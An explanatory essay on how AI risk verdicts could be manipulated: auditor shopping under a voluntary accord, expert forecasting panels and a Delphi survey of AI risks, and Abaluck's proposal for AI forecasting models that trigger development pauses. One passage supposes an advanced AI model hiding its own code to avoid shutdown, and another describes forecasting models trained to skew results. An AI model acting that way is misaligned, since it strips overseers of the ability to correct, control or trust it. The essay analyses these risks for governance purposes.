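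Developers have more opportunity to manipulate the verdict, because each company hires its own auditor. Suppose a company considers five candidates, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of being lenient. If the company can tell which ones are lenient, it has a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one. It can hire someone else instead of trying to discredit a strict auditor. Random assignment from a list of approved auditors would prevent this, although the companies would then have a reason to influence the list.

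An auditor's findings aren't legally binding either. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that President Donald Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

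The accord allows for its measures to become law later. Legal force would give the auditors' findings more weight, but companies could still seek out lenient auditors if the law let them choose. The deadline for hiring auditors has not yet passed, so nobody can tell how the companies will treat an unwelcome finding.

### Where could a regulator get its numbers?

Governments may soon want estimates they can act on. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the US, Britain or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

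The panel's own forecasts are one possible source of numbers. The institute surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and reports a median for each group. In its summary of the May and June 2026 survey, the institute does not explain how it recruited the experts, so readers cannot tell from the summary how easily an advocate or a developer's ally could join. Reporting medians limits how far one member could shift a group's result with an extreme forecast.

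The choice of question has a larger effect. The median expert puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 per cent if AI progress is slow and 1 per cent if it is rapid. A regulator with a limit of 0.1 per cent for that period would accept the risk in the slow scenario and reject it in the rapid one. Advocates and developers could therefore argue over which scenario to use without trying to change who is on the panel. Both scenarios can be reasonable, and the choice is visible because the institute publishes both results.

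The Delphi study of 272 experts, which MIT summarises on its website, is more open to recruitment. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

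They recruited participants by inviting people from a database of researchers and other professionals, asking participants to nominate colleagues, contacting professional networks, and putting a self-nomination form online. Invitations and nominations reached 826 people, of whom 163 completed the survey. The other 109 panel members, two-fifths of the total, apparently came through the public form or the networks.

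To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Relevant jobs included those at AI research labs and AI safety organisations, so people from both sides of a dispute could join without lying about their qualifications. Participants chose which of the 24 kinds of risk they knew enough about to rate, and between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

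For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and Saeri and colleagues averaged the answers. Suppose 34 people rate a risk and give catastrophe an average probability of 9 per cent. One newcomer could raise the average to 10 per cent by answering 44 per cent. With 163 raters and the same starting average, two newcomers would each have to answer about 92 per cent.

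Someone who wants a lower figure has much less power. On the panel of 34, a newcomer who answered 100 per cent would raise the average by 2.6 percentage points, while one who answered zero would lower it by less than 0.3. The same imbalance lets high estimates dominate an average on the example panel.

### What did the 10 per cent figure mean?

The study found that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no additional measures against AI risks. A catastrophe could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm to democracy, privacy or other intangible goods, such as the global collapse of democracy.

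The researchers originally set the financial threshold for a catastrophic loss at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test because some AI-related risks already appeared to cause more than $10 billion in damage. The change was sensible, but it left a gap in the scale. Losses of $100 million to $10 billion counted as severe and losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, so a participant who expected a loss of $50 billion had to round it up or down.

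Saeri and colleagues describe 10 per cent as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold, and warn that small changes to the scale could move some risks across it. The average for false or misleading information was 12.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.9 to 18.1. Even with honest answers, a different sample of experts might have put that risk below 10 per cent.

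Readers also cannot simply combine the 18 risks. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing such a conclusion, because they did not ask about the combined probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. Some categories overlap too. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

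Saeri and colleagues are cautious about the 10 per cent line, but they also argue, as does MIT's summary, that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. If a regulator adopted that view, 10 per cent would become a tolerance limit, and future participants would know what number to aim for. The 2025 participants had much less reason to manipulate their answers, because no regulator was going to apply a limit to them.

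The paper does not report any sign of strategic answers, but it warns that people who nominate themselves for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. That could inflate the averages even if everyone answered honestly. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could remove the highest few answers for each risk and count how many risks still reached 10 per cent. A large drop in that count would show that a few people had a lot of influence, but not that they had answered dishonestly.

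### Who would gain by moving a forecast?

Abaluck's proposal would tie a regulatory decision directly to a probability. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasting models with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer. Each model would forecast the probability of specific disasters over periods of one month to a year. If the risk rose above a set level, the regulator would halt development of advanced models while people audited their safety. Development could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

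A test can reveal a dangerous ability only after a model has acquired it. The regulator would use forecasts because they could give it time to act beforehand. Abaluck leaves the exact limit open, but considers a chance of extinction above 10 per cent within a year high enough to require immediate action.

A developer would gain from forecasts that are too low, and could get them by hiding evidence from the forecasting models. Abaluck therefore recommends audits to check that the records are complete, and penalties ranging from fines to criminal prosecution. An advanced AI model might also hide its own code to avoid being shut down, and Abaluck thinks regulators probably cannot prevent this entirely.

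A rival could gain from a high forecast if the pause applied to only one company. The forecasting models would come from leading developers, and a company might train its model to produce forecasts that are too high for competitors or too low for its own products. Abaluck suggests using models from several sources and not telling developers which ones. That would help, but a company could probably guess which models were used because few companies make the best ones.

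Abaluck suggests that the headline figure could be the highest probability among different kinds of disaster. An advocate could then raise that figure by getting the agency to track another kind of disaster, just as an extra expert can raise the upper bound under a worst-case rule. Abaluck leaves open how to combine several models' forecasts of the same disaster. If the agency also used the highest of those forecasts, whoever chose the models could change the verdict by adding or removing a model.

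Both sides could also try to change the question. Abaluck's example is the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029, if OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 by June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. This precision removes much of the ambiguity an advocate could exploit. But a developer would want the agency to ask about a release *with* the safeguards, and the two forecasts could easily fall on opposite sides of the limit. The agency should ask about the release the developer actually intends to make, then check that the safeguards are in place.

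Someone could also manipulate a verdict through prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price serves as a forecast, and Abaluck wants the AI models to use these prices as evidence. If few people trade a contract, a modest sum can move its price. Suppose someone pushes the price of a one-year catastrophe contract from 2 to 5 pence per pound of payout, although the true probability is 2 per cent. A trader who bets against the catastrophe pays 95 pence for an expected payout of 98 pence, an expected profit of about 3 per cent after a year. That may not attract enough traders to correct the price. An investor who had bet on a fall in a developer's share price might be willing to pay to keep the forecast high.

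Only the forecasting models' probabilities would be public, and the regulator would keep their explanations sealed to protect trade secrets. Outsiders could therefore see that a forecast had risen, but not whether the cause was new evidence, a manipulated market or a change of forecasting model.

Abaluck also wants proof that the models can match human forecasters before a regulator relies on them. In mid-2026, the best models were about as accurate as the median forecaster from the general public, but less accurate than superforecasters. Regulators could test the models on frequent events such as model releases and benchmark scores. Good results would be encouraging, but would not show that the models could forecast a catastrophe or stay accurate once companies stood to gain or lose billions of pounds from the answer.
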